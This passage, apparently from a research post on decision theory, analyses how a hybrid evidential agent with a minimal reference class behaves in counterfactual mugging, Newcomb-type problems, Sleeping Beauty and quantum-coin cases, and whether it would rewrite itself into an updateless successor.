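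Omega could avoid the lie by saying, "Either the coin landed tails, or I am simulating you to find out what you would do." This is true in both worlds, and the hybrid still pays. But the agent has now not learned how the coin landed, and the hybrid pays because it thinks heads is still possible. Paying in the simulation version therefore does not show that it would pay in Nesov's problem, where the agent knows that the coin landed tails.

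### A test for any predictor

The following steps determine whether a simulation changes the hybrid's choice in a given problem.

1. Write down exactly what the agent observes when it chooses.
2. Take each world that this observation seems to exclude, and ask whether the predictor runs the agent on the same observation there. If it does, keep the world.
3. Check that the agent cares about whatever the simulated choice affects.
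4. If the problem does not specify how the predictor works, treat each possible method as a separate world with its own probability.

Applied to counterfactual mugging with Nesov's amounts, the test gives these answers for a hybrid that cares about the real payout.

| How Omega predicts on heads | Who hears "tails" on heads? | What the hybrid does |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent and tells it the coin landed tails | A simulated copy | Pays |
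| Compares the agent with similar people | Nobody | Refuses |
| Proves from the agent's code what it would do | Nobody | Refuses |
| Unknown, with more than a 1% chance of a simulation that hears "tails" | Perhaps a simulated copy | Pays |

In the second step, two observations count as the same only if they match exactly. If Omega asks a simulated agent what it *would* do after tails, that agent's observation differs from that of an agent who sees the coin land tails. The hybrid might answer that it would pay, because the answer costs nothing, and then refuse when the coin really lands tails, so Omega could not predict it accurately by that method. Even a clock showing a different time in the simulated room would make the observations different. A looser definition could ignore the clock, but anyone using it would have to explain which differences matter, and Conitzer's white and black rooms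 show that treating different observations alike can cost the agent money.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver decides whether to offer a lift by reading the traveller's face, so nobody sees the city before the decision is made. A hybrid that sees the city can therefore be sure it has already been rescued, and it keeps its $1,000. If the driver instead ran a copy of each traveller and showed it a simulated city, the hybrid would pay, because on seeing the city it might be the copy, with the driver still deciding whether to offer the lift.

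## How to tell a fact about location from a fact about the world

The hybrid pays Omega if there is a simulated copy of it in the heads world, because that world then also contains someone who hears "tails". It also pays if the coin lands heads in some parts of the world and tails in other parts of the same world. Its choice therefore depends on whether "the coin landed tails" is a fact about the world or about the agent's place in it.

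One test is to imagine an outsider who knows everything that ever happens in a world. If the outsider could answer a question once told who is asking, but not before, the question is about location. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) uses a similar test, based on whether the question makes sense in the third person. Suppose a machine makes two identical copies of someone, then dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can wonder what colour its hair is. That question is purely about location, because the outsider already knows which copy got which dye.

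Now suppose one of the dyes stings, and the copy with sore eyes does not know which. It can ask its question in the same words, but the question is now about the world, because someone outside the experiment could also wonder whether the copy with sore eyes has blue or green hair.

### A quantum coin

On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* explains that someone is certain to see each result, so the probability of heads can only be an observer's credence that she will become the copy that sees heads. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, focus on the moment after the branches have split but before the observer has seen the result, when she does not know which branch she is in.

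Physicists often call these branches "worlds", but in the hybrid a single possible world includes both branches. Adlam likewise counts an entire multiverse as one possible world. The hybrid's four steps are then as follows.

1. There is one possible world, containing a heads branch and a tails branch of equal weight.
2. Someone in the tails branch hears Omega report tails, so the hybrid does not cross the world out.
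3. Paying gains $10,000 in the heads branch and loses $100 in the tails branch. Weighted by branch, the total is $4,950.
4. The hybrid pays.

If the coin lands only one way, the hybrid refuses, as before. The agent hears the same words and Omega offers the same amounts in both cases, so the difference in the agent's choice comes entirely from the physics of the coin.

As with simulations, the third step assumes that the agent cares about whoever collects the $10,000. It also assumes that the agent values branches by their quantum-mechanical weight. If the heads branch had only 0.5% of the weight, paying would be worth $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50, and the hybrid would refuse. An agent that counted the two branches equally would still pay. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that it is tempting to treat all branches as equally likely, but argue against it.

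Nesov's stipulation that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches avoids the problem. With the usual amounts, the hybrid refuses if the heads branches have less than 1/101 of the total weight. It would still pay if the prize were large enough, such as $100 million when heads has a millionth of the weight. If the coin lands tails in every branch, no prize would be enough.

A large universe can have the same effect without quantum branches. Suppose people just like the agent meet Omega in many distant regions, and tiny differences in how Omega tosses the coin make the coin land heads in about half of the regions. "The coin landed tails here" is then a fact about location, and a hybrid that cares equally about all the regions pays. To rule this out, Nesov's stipulation would have to cover regions as well as branches.

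The hybrid's choice in transparent Newcomb can change too. Suppose a quantum event makes the predictor err in 1% of branches by weight. The world then contains both full and empty boxes whatever the agent's policy, so seeing a full box doesn't rule out any possible world. The hybrid therefore compares average payoffs across all branches. Leaving the $1,000 when the box is full averages $990,010 and taking it averages $11,000, so the hybrid leaves it.

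In the Sleeping Beauty problem, by contrast, the kind of coin does not affect the hybrid's bets. If Beauty learns that it is Tuesday, she can rule out heads if the coin is ordinary, but with a quantum coin she cannot rule out a world that has a heads branch. She pays up to £1 for Armstrong's coupon either way, because her answer changes nothing in the heads branch, where nobody offers her a coupon on Tuesday. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* recounts a dispute over whether many-worlds implies 1/2 or 1/3 for a quantum version of the problem, but the hybrid can bet without settling it.

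An agent may also be unsure whether many-worlds is true. Let *m* be its prior probability for many-worlds, and suppose that if many-worlds is false, the coin has a single outcome, with heads and tails equally likely. Hearing "tails" then rules out only the single-outcome world where the coin landed heads. Paying scores 4,950*m* − 50(1 − *m*), so the hybrid pays if *m* is above 1%.

### A digit of pi

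Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, counting an even digit as heads and an odd one as tails. The digit is the same in every branch and every region, so it is not a fact about location. It is also the same in every possible world, so it is not a fact about the world either.

The hybrid's choice depends on which worlds it lists in the first step. If the digit is odd and the agent lists only worlds that are really possible, the list contains no heads world, so the hybrid refuses. A fully updateless agent with the same list also refuses.

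An agent that has not worked out the digit might instead list an "even" world and an "odd" world, each with probability 1/2, although one of them is impossible. When Omega reports an odd digit, the hybrid rules out the "even" world and refuses to pay, as it would with an ordinary coin. The fully updateless agent keeps both worlds and pays, provided that it makes sense to assign prior probability to false mathematical claims.

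A LessWrong discussion, *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, starts with a physical coin because the mathematical one is harder. In one program, the agent decides whether to give the predictor $10. In another, the predictor gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid. By stipulation, the agent cares about both programs equally, so paying is worth $90 in total. An updateless agent can decide from this alone. The hybrid also needs to know whether both programs really run, because it pays if they do and refuses if only one does.

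### When someone makes every observation

The hybrid learns about the world by ruling out worlds in which nobody has its observation. If the candidate worlds are large enough, this may rule out hardly any of them. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that black holes emit matter at random, so each has a minuscule chance of producing a brain in any given state. With infinitely many black holes, every experience a human could have will occur in some brain.

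Bostrom compares two theories of the radiation left over from the early universe, one in which its temperature is 2.7 kelvin and one in which it is 3.1. Astronomers measure 2.7. But if the universe is large enough, someone gets a reading of 2.7 on either theory, even if only because they are deluded. So the fact that someone gets this reading is no evidence for either theory, and the minimal-reference-class rule uses only that fact.

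The hybrid may then pay Omega even if the coin is ordinary and Omega tosses it only once. If a stray brain in the heads world seems to hear Omega report tails, the hybrid cannot rule that world out, so it counts the $10,000. The brain's rarity makes no difference, because the rule depends only on whether *anyone* has the observation. An agent that can rule out almost nothing considers nearly the same worlds as a fully updateless agent, and differs mainly in choosing one response at a time.

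A defender of the hybrid could count only accurate observations. Bostrom replies that random processes can produce a working instrument along with the brain that reads it, so accurate readings of every kind occur somewhere. The defence works better for the digit of pi, because a deluded brain in the "even" world might think the digit is odd, but nobody there could correctly observe that it is odd.

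Bostrom's own solution is to treat the evidence as "we observe this" and reason as though we were a random sample of all observers. Far more observers get a reading of 2.7 if that is the true temperature, so the measurement supports the right theory. But this gives up the minimal reference class, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes that evidential reasoners who reason this way are vulnerable to a Dutch book of their own.

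### Strange credences and sensible bets

An example from Conitzer raises a similar problem in a much smaller setting. Experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and show her the first coin, then wake her on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, and show her the second. She cannot tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

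When she sees heads, the Halfer Rule, which is the hybrid's rule for worlds, only rules out two tails. The three remaining worlds (heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads) get 1/3 each, so the probability of a match falls to 1/3, as it would have if she had seen tails. The obvious answer is 1/2, since how one fair coin lands is no evidence about whether the other matches it. On Sunday she therefore gives a match probability 1/2 while knowing that she will soon give it 1/3. If the experimenters tell her which day it is after she sees the coin, her answer goes back to 1/2.

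The hybrid still bets correctly. Suppose that whenever Beauty sees heads, she can bet $1 at even odds that the coins match. She wins twice if both landed heads, and loses once in each of the other two worlds. The expected total is (2 − 1 − 1)/3, or zero, so she treats the bet as fair, as someone who answered 1/2 would.

Conitzer considers another rule for halfers, which treats the present awakening as a random draw from all of Beauty's awakenings. This rule gives 1/2 in this example, but 1/3 if the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. The hybrid has credence 1/3 in both versions and regards the even-odds bet as fair in both.

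However, this depends on treating heads and tails as separate decisions. Suppose Beauty assumes that she would bet the same way after seeing tails. On Sunday she can take a fair bet that wins $3 if the coins match and loses $3 otherwise. At each awakening she can take a bet that loses $2 if they match and wins $1 if they differ. Having ruled out two tails, she values the waking bet at (−4 + 2 + 2)/3, or zero, so a few extra cents will persuade her to take it. If she takes every bet, she loses about $1 whether or not the coins match.

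Quantum coins produce the same mixture of strange credences and sensible bets. Suppose the hybrid gives many-worlds a prior probability of 1% and then sees ten quantum coin tosses. If each coin lands only one way, the sequence it sees had a chance of 1 in 1,024. If many-worlds is true, someone was bound to see that sequence, so the hybrid's credence in many-worlds rises to about 91%, whatever the sequence. But a branch with that sequence has only 1/1,024 of the total weight, and the hybrid scales down any winnings there by the same factor. If someone could settle a bet on many-worlds, the hybrid would therefore still bet as though its probability were 1%.

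In Bostrom's example, the hybrid can even bet like a cosmologist. Suppose the universe is finite, and a trillion times more observers get a reading of 2.7 if that is the true temperature than if it is not. The reading does not change the hybrid's credences, but a bet on 2.7 wins for a trillion times more copies if 2.7 is right than it loses for if 2.7 is wrong. The hybrid will therefore accept very unfavourable odds on 2.7.

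By the same reasoning, the hybrid favours any theory on which it has more copies, even if a theory with fewer copies fits the observation equally well. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* accepts a version of this, arguing that we should act as if the multiverse is very large because our choices would then have more impact. If the universe is infinite, both totals may be infinite, and the agent would then need another way to compare them.

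DiGiovanni would still be concerned even if the agent bet sensibly. As with the red jackets, an agent that cared only about its own winnings would need different credences to bet well, and it is odd for beliefs about the world to depend on how altruistic an agent is.

### Is there anything to be uncertain about?

Adlam argues that only consistency constrains how an agent divides its credence among places in a single world. In one of her examples, five copies of someone receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and nurses feed each copy in proportion to its number while it sleeps. On waking, each copy bets on its own number before finding out how heavy it is. If the copies want the most winners, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and the heaviest outweighs the two lightest together, they should all bet on 10. The best bet depends on whose winnings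 matter to them, and there is no further fact about the odds for them to discover.

This view supports half of the hybrid's design. Adlam thinks that evidence can constrain the probabilities of whole worlds, and that double halving, which is also the hybrid's answer, is the right response to Sleeping Beauty. But on her view, the agent doesn't have to care about quantum branches in proportion to their weight. An agent that cared only about its own branch would refuse to pay Omega even if the coin were quantum.

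When the coin is quantum, an agent that took full account of being in the tails branch would also pay, if it cared about the heads branch and treated its choice as evidence of what Omega predicted there. So ignoring location isn't what makes the hybrid pay in this case either.

Schwarz lists Robert Stalnaker, Ofra Magidor, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever among the philosophers who think that all genuine information is about the objective world. If they are right, there is no self-locating information for the hybrid to ignore. Schwarz takes the opposite view. He can see that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but he can't see who he is, where he is or what the date is. If all observation is like this, the hybrid has to translate it into "someone, somewhere, sees a red wall", which carries almost no information in a large universe.

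Dai's updateless procedure doesn't need to distinguish facts about location from facts about the world. There is only one program however many places it runs in, so an agent that thinks of itself as the program never has to ask which run it is. If heads and tails have equal weight, it pays Omega whether they are branches, distant regions or alternative worlds. But the agent still has to decide how much weight to give each, and if both are real, that depends partly on what it values.

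## How to test whether the agent would rewrite itself

Once the hybrid learns that the coin landed tails, it sees no reason to give Omega $100. The day before the toss, it does not know how the coin will land and could still win the $10,000. If someone offers it a different decision procedure that day, it has to judge its future refusal to pay while heads is still possible.

### Putting a price on a new procedure

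Suppose that before the toss, an engineer offers to replace the hybrid's procedure, for *k* dollars, with one that pays Omega. The hybrid evaluates this offer with the same four steps it uses for any other choice.

1. The heads world and the tails world each have probability 1/2.
2. The agent receives the offer in both worlds, so it crosses out neither.
3. If it accepts, it will gain $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails, minus *k* either way. If it declines, it will refuse Omega and get nothing.
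4. It accepts if *k* is below $4,950.

If the hybrid is unsure whether it will ever meet Omega, the most it will pay to rewrite itself shrinks in proportion to the chance of meeting. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, it will pay up to $4.95. In transparent Newcomb with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, rewriting itself to leave the thousand raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so it will pay up to $979,010.

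Once the hybrid has heard "tails", it gives the engineer a different answer, because it now expects the new procedure to cost it $100 and bring in nothing. It declines even if the work is free, and would pay up to $100 to stop the engineer. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an overview on LessWrong, describes the same reversal in ordinary causal and evidential agents, which refuse to pay Omega when asked but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Being updateless about its own location neither causes nor prevents the hybrid's reversal.

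The hybrid would also pay to remove a weakness that comes from its evidential half. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial trader that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who predicts the trader perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal and may then demand $100 million. As with the termite letter, the demand comes only if there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and the trader will refuse, so the hybrid pays. Before any demand arrives, it can see that an agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

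| Problem | Most the hybrid would pay for the rewrite beforehand | Most it would pay to prevent the rewrite afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $100 |
| Counterfactual mugging, with a simulated copy that hears "tails" on heads | $0 | $0 |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | $9,900 | $100 |
| Transparent Newcomb, response to a full box checked | $979,010 | $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, response to an empty box checked | $979,990 | $1,000 |
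| Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail | $99.6 million | $50 million |

When Omega runs a simulation that hears "tails", the hybrid already pays, so a new procedure would not change what it does.

### Conditions for a fair test

The new procedure has to control what the agent does later. DiGiovanni stresses in *Against dynamic consistency* that intending to leave the thousand does not bind the person who will see the full box. If the hybrid only resolves to pay Omega, it will run its four steps again after hearing "tails" and refuse. An accurate Omega will foresee this, so the resolution earns the agent nothing.

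The agent must also expect problems in which its observations would change its mind. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, updatelessness makes no difference in a game where an agent faces its twin and each makes a single decision without observing anything first. A hybrid that expected only such games would have no reason to rewrite itself.

The hybrid would rewrite itself only if the expected gain exceeded the cost, including the risk of a mistake. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting Omega, the expected gain is $4.95. A one-in-a-million chance of a programming error that costs $5 million would cancel that gain.

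Finally, nobody in the test may reward or punish the rewrite itself. If a billionaire paid $1 million to anyone who adopted a rule of choosing in alphabetical order, almost any agent might adopt it, and we would learn nothing about what was wrong with its old procedure. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski gives the example of an Omega that threatens everything you hold dear unless you edit yourself. Demski counts an agent as inconsistent only if it regrets choices that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. These changes include learning how a coin landed, but not having Omega replace the agent's prior.

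Omega rewards agents for being willing to pay, whatever procedure makes them willing. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make the same distinction in *Understanding Trust*. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in one programming language instead of another.

### What the hybrid turns into

So far, the engineer has offered a procedure for one problem. If the hybrid can write its own replacement, it will use its present credences to compare complete policies for everything that might happen from now on, and build an agent that carries out the best one. This successor is a fully updateless agent whose fixed prior is the hybrid's credences at the moment of rewriting.

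*Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses "updateless" similarly, for an agent that follows the policy another decision theory would pick when the agent is created. The hybrid may choose its policy much later, after it has ruled out many worlds.

Suppose Omega tossed a coin yesterday, and the hybrid has seen that it landed tails. Omega has not yet asked for the $100. Tomorrow it will toss another coin and play a separate game on the same terms. Today the hybrid can rewrite itself.

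| Policy | Value by today's credences | Value by the original prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for both coins | $4,850 | $9,900 |
| Pay only for tomorrow's coin | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only for yesterday's coin | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Pay for neither | $0 | $0 |

The successor pays if tomorrow's coin lands tails but refuses to pay for yesterday's coin. An agent that had been updateless from the start would pay for both. Judged by the original prior, the hybrid lost $4,950 in expectation by waiting until today, but by its current beliefs, no action would recover that money.

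The hybrid's choice to rewrite itself depends on what it knows about the coin, not on when Omega tossed it. If Omega had tossed yesterday's coin in secret, the hybrid would still give heads a probability of 1/2, and its successor would pay. If a rumour had lowered that probability to 10%, becoming a payer would still have an expected value of $910. The hybrid would stop wanting to become a payer only if its credence in heads fell below 1 in 101.

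A variant from Demski and colleagues shows when the date of the rewrite matters. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. On heads Omega asks for $10, and on tails it may pay $100. In one version, Omega pays if the agent would have handed over the $10 after seeing the same demonstration. In another, the probability that Omega pays equals the agent's chance of handing over the $10, averaged across every demonstration the agent might have seen.

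Suppose ten demonstration tosses all land heads, which makes the chance of heads on the next toss 11/12. In the version that considers only this demonstration, paying is worthwhile when the chance of heads is below 10/11, so an agent that was updateless from the start and a hybrid that rewrites itself after the demonstration both refuse. In the averaging version, Demski and colleagues find that an agent updateless from the start should pay regardless of what it saw. The hybrid's successor still refuses. Ten heads in a row had a prior probability of only 1/11, so a policy of paying after them adds about $0.76 to its expected winnings and costs about $9.17. If the hybrid had rewritten itself before the demonstration, its successor would have paid.

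Like the hybrid, the successor evaluates policies evidentially and adds up the payoffs of all its copies. It also inherits credences that give no extra weight to worlds with more copies. If Sleeping Beauty is a hybrid agent and rewrites herself just after waking, she fixes the probability of heads at 1/2. An evidential agent that weights worlds by copies would fix it at 1/3 and keep counting the extra awakening twice. The successor drops the hybrid's second step, so it rules out no further worlds when choosing and selects all its responses together.

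### Why the successor would keep its procedure

The hybrid wants to change because it foresees that its later credences will lead it away from the policy it now prefers. The successor judges its policy by the same credences on every later day. When Omega asks for $100 after tomorrow's toss, the successor still calculates that a policy of paying is worth $4,950, so it has no reason to let an engineer turn it into an agent that refuses.

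Demski and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no modification. For example, a robot could take a soldering iron to its own circuits, or it could pretend to and then act as the altered robot would have. If the world is fair in their sense, the two plans have equal value, so an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. The proof works for any prior, so it covers a successor that starts from the hybrid's credences.

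Choosing the whole policy at once is essential. In one of their examples, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. An agent that chooses one response at a time and expects to press red on the other occasion will press red now. The hybrid can get stuck the same way, because being told that this is the second time changes its observation. Before the game, it would pay up to $5 for a procedure that presses green twice. The example involves neither a predictor nor a world that the agent has ruled out, so the hybrid has a reason to rewrite itself even outside the two main problems.

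Demski and colleagues find their proof unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot calculate all its responses at once. They also prove that an updateless agent choosing one response at a time will not prefer to modify itself if it never gets stuck as in the button game. A further proof covers an agent that does not know its future actions but knows the rule it will use to choose them. But each modification may change only one response, and the agent must estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew them.

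### What a causal agent would become

The date of Omega's prediction has not mattered so far, because the hybrid evaluates acts evidentially. Suppose Omega made its prediction last week, before the engineer arrived, and foresaw whether the agent would accept the engineer's offer. The hybrid treats accepting as evidence that Omega predicted it would pay, so it still values the new procedure at $4,950. A causal agent takes last week's prediction as fixed, so the only effect it expects from the new procedure is losing $100 on tails. It therefore values the change at −$50 and declines.

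| Situation at the time of the rewrite | Hybrid's successor | Causal agent's successor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has seen the coin land tails | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent does not know the result, but Omega has already made its prediction | Pays | Refuses |
| The agent does not know the result, and Omega will predict by examining the successor | Pays | Pays |

The result in the middle row depends on Omega being able to foresee whether the agent would rewrite itself. If Omega knew what each procedure would do but not whether the agent would switch procedures, accepting the offer would give no evidence about last week's prediction, and the hybrid would decline too.

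Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site, describes the causal agent's successor in Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if Omega examines the successor itself, but takes both if Omega examined the original agent and worked out what it would write. Any agents that the successor creates will apply the same cutoff, the moment when the original agent first wrote code. The cutoff depends on what the rewrite can affect rather than on when the prediction is made, so a prediction made next year from an old copy of the source code still counts as one that the rewrite cannot change.

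A causal agent treats a binding contract in the same way. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem will sign a contract to take one box, but only if it can sign before the prediction. Sometimes that is impossible. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that reads the agent's DNA at birth, and a causal agent facing this predictor will prefer to take both boxes however early in life it plans.

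A causal agent judges a successor by the earnings that adopting it would cause, so it won't always adopt the procedure that earns the most. Adopting a successor can't change a prediction already made, so the agent calculates that taking both boxes in that case would earn its successor $1,000 more. It will therefore make its successor updateless except about predictions made before the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the cutoff with a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a causal agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because both resulting agents will then cooperate. If its first chance comes after the copying, it will decline, because it regards the other copy's choice as independent of its own. The hybrid does not need to rewrite itself at either time. As long as the copies observe the same thing,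 it chooses for both and cooperates.

In Soares and Fallenstein's *retro blackmail* case, a researcher obtains an agent's original source code and considers releasing a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse. A causal agent may expect the virus to arrive whether or not it installs the patch, because the researcher is predicting from the old code. In that case, it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid installing the patch.

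The hybrid would install the patch because, if the researcher predicts accurately, installing it is evidence that the researcher foresaw this and will not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein still consider evidential decision theory unstable, for reasons similar to those that apply to causal decision theory. The hybrid's willingness to pay for a new procedure before a coin toss supports that judgement.

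The hybrid's successor may have a cutoff of its own. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an evidential agent's successor will try to benefit people whose choices were correlated with its parent's choice to rewrite itself. The successor will not cooperate in the same direct way with people whose choices become correlated with its own only after the rewrite. It will also look for evidence about whom its parent was correlated with, and change whom it tries to benefit as it learns more.

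### Freezing or dropping selfish values

The prices above assume that, before the toss, the hybrid cares equally about itself in the heads and tails worlds. An agent's concern for itself can change as it learns more, which gives it another reason to rewrite itself.

In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both future copies and wants the chooser to give the other copy two units, but the chooser will care only about itself and keep the one unit. A hybrid that counted only payoffs to instances sharing its present observation would change its preference in the same way, because only one copy observes being asked to choose.

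Dai's post considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent could value its own perceptions, as AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a learning agent, does. It could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made that observation. Or its values could contain a detailed description of itself from the beginning. Agents of the first two kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and are not reflectively stable. The third kind avoids this problem, but humans are not born with such a description.

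An agent whose concern narrows as it learns would, by its present values, want to stop the narrowing, so it would write a fixed copy of those values into its successor. Dai points out that humans might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake all along and undo it by returning to earlier values. Someone who returned to their values from before their first observation would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. Dai also considers keeping the unstable procedure, perhaps because people value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien, but does not choose among these options.

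The same question arises for the hybrid's credences. An agent that has stopped caring about the heads world makes the same choices as one that has ruled it out, because an outcome adds nothing to an expected value if either its probability or its value is zero. When the hybrid rewrites itself after seeing yesterday's coin land tails, the new version keeps ignoring the world where that coin landed heads. It would consider that world again only if it wanted to return to its earlier beliefs, and its procedure gives it no reason to.

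In a later exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai considered what happens if many agents rewrite themselves. An agent will often expect its future self to act against its present wishes, but may not want to settle every detail now because that future self will be able to think better. It should then become updateless and stop giving itself special weight, but leave the details for later. If this is common, the descendants of agents that rewrote themselves will eventually make most decisions in the universe. Dai found it strange that updating on one's own location could be correct if hardly anyone did it. DiGiovanni replied that those descendants ignore new evidence because their predecessors bound them to, and that someone without such a predecessor is in a different position.

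Dai then asked which prior a person should return to. An adult who becomes updateless relative to today's credences might think they would have done the same at fifteen if they had known about the idea. They could treat their failure to do so as a historical accident and act as though they had. DiGiovanni saw nothing to correct, because the younger self never actually made that resolution. The hybrid's procedure already picks out today's credences for an agent that follows it strictly. Dai's question is harder for people, who follow no exact formula and can be persuaded by a philosophical argument to change how they decide.

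### Whether only complete updatelessness is stable

A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent should accept an offer today to become something that pays Omega tomorrow. The commenter concludes that a reflectively consistent agent must be fully updateless, and that unstable theories are not worth studying because an AI would not keep them for long. Another LessWrong argument for full updatelessness treats building a successor as committing to a policy for the whole future. On that view, an agent is guaranteed to build a successor identical to itself only if it already decides everything from its current prior and will keep doing so.

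This proves that the hybrid is unstable if the conditions for a fair test hold. A single foreseeable coin toss is enough, because the hybrid's present credences favour paying and its later ones will not. But the argument does not prove that the hybrid would pay in Nesov's original problem if it could first rewrite itself only after learning the result, because it would then value becoming a payer at −$100. It would become an agent that pays for every coin only if it could rewrite itself before learning anything about any of them.

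Calling an agent "fully updateless" also doesn't specify which prior it uses. A hybrid that rewrote itself on Monday and one that did so on Tuesday could disagree about whether to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a coin whose result both saw on Monday night. Each would be satisfied with its own procedure, so stability alone doesn't show which has the right policy. A hybrid that expected no such problems would gain nothing by rewriting itself and could remain a hybrid indefinitely.

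Demski calls choosing a policy from one's own prior the "trivial solution" to reflective consistency. It is much less trivial when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin flip with whether some huge number is prime. An agent that has thought about this for too long will know the answer and refuse to pay, while one that has hardly thought at all may not understand the game. Demski sees no clear point between these extremes at which the agent should stop thinking and choose its policy. Demski and colleagues add that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing time can be almost arbitrary, so a policy chosen too early could be terrible.

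The successor may also meet possibilities that its parent never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers an agent that commits to a policy and later becomes aware of a possibility that would have led it to choose a different one. The post proposes that the agent should add that possibility to its prior and then reconsider its plan. Such an agent can still ignore the result of Omega's toss when it chooses, but its prior can change after it rewrites itself.

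## Whether the instability counts against the agent

A hybrid that expects to meet Omega would pay to stop being a hybrid. The commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* who dismissed unstable theories was predicting what agents will do. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and consider a decision procedure flawed if an agent using it would replace it.

The prediction is right about any hybrid that expects such games and can easily rewrite itself. But the hybrid would still be worth studying, because what it learns before the rewrite determines which coin flips its successor will pay on.

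Instability alone does not show that the hybrid is irrational. A spy who expects capture might take a pill that erases her memory, and nobody would conclude that remembering things is irrational. But the spy cannot forget at will, whereas only the hybrid's own way of choosing stops it from paying Omega. Someone who thinks instability is a fault will say that a good decision procedure should not need an engineer to modify the agent before it can do something already within its power.

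Whether the instability counts against the agent also depends on what "unstable" means. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto calls a decision theory stable if it always acts as it would if it could bind itself in advance. A commenter pointed out that philosophers usually require only that an agent not abandon its own plans. A *sophisticated* chooser never does, because it predicts its later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated hybrid expects to refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay and meets this weaker standard.

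Dai replied that a sophisticated chooser would still rewrite itself before the toss. The commenter compared this to failing to be *self-recommending*, a term for theories that permit their own use. The hybrid can therefore be consistent before the toss without being self-recommending. The commenter also asked whether instability in Soto's sense is a fault, since the definition already uses as its standard an agent that can bind itself.

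### Ranking only the available acts

DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that a decision theory ranks only the acts an agent can still perform. Before the toss, the agent can bind itself to pay, and that is its best option. After tails, an agent that made no commitment can pay or refuse, and refusing is better. These rankings do not conflict, because the agent has different options and beliefs each time.

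One objection is that an agent that always commits to act as though it had not updated makes no use of its updated beliefs, so it is unclear in what sense it holds them. DiGiovanni replies that an agent uses its beliefs whenever it has a real decision to make, including when it decides whether to commit. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a similar view called "time-slice rationality".

If this argument works, it justifies refusing to pay Omega. However, the agent DiGiovanni wants to defend, an evidential agent that weights worlds by copies, also refuses. The usual reason for preferring the hybrid is Briggs's Dutch book, which DiGiovanni answers in the same way, so anyone who accepts the answer loses that reason. Someone could reject the answer because they think Beauty's plan on Sunday should govern her later choices, but they would then have to explain why a plan made before Omega's toss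 should not govern the choice to pay.

A defender of the hybrid could answer that Beauty loses money in every world, while refusing Omega costs money only in the heads world. On this defense, an agent should never follow a policy that does worse than another in every world. But the hybrid breaks this rule in the symmetric mugging, where refusing costs it $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

A better defence relies on a view of self-location instead of Dutch books. On this view, I was always going to be the person I am, so I learn nothing about the world from being this person instead of someone else. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this view, which supports the hybrid's credences directly. Without that support, the hybrid keeps heads at 1/2 only because it evaluates acts evidentially. People unsure whether to reason evidentially or causally would then have to adjust their beliefs about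 the coin to match, which DiGiovanni calls "bizarrely ad hoc". The argument from available acts therefore defends the hybrid only if there is an independent case for the minimal-reference-class rule.

### Treating the earlier plan as authoritative

Some people take it as a basic principle that an agent should follow the policy with the highest ex ante value. DiGiovanni does not claim to refute them, but sees no motivation for deciding as if the coin had not yet landed.

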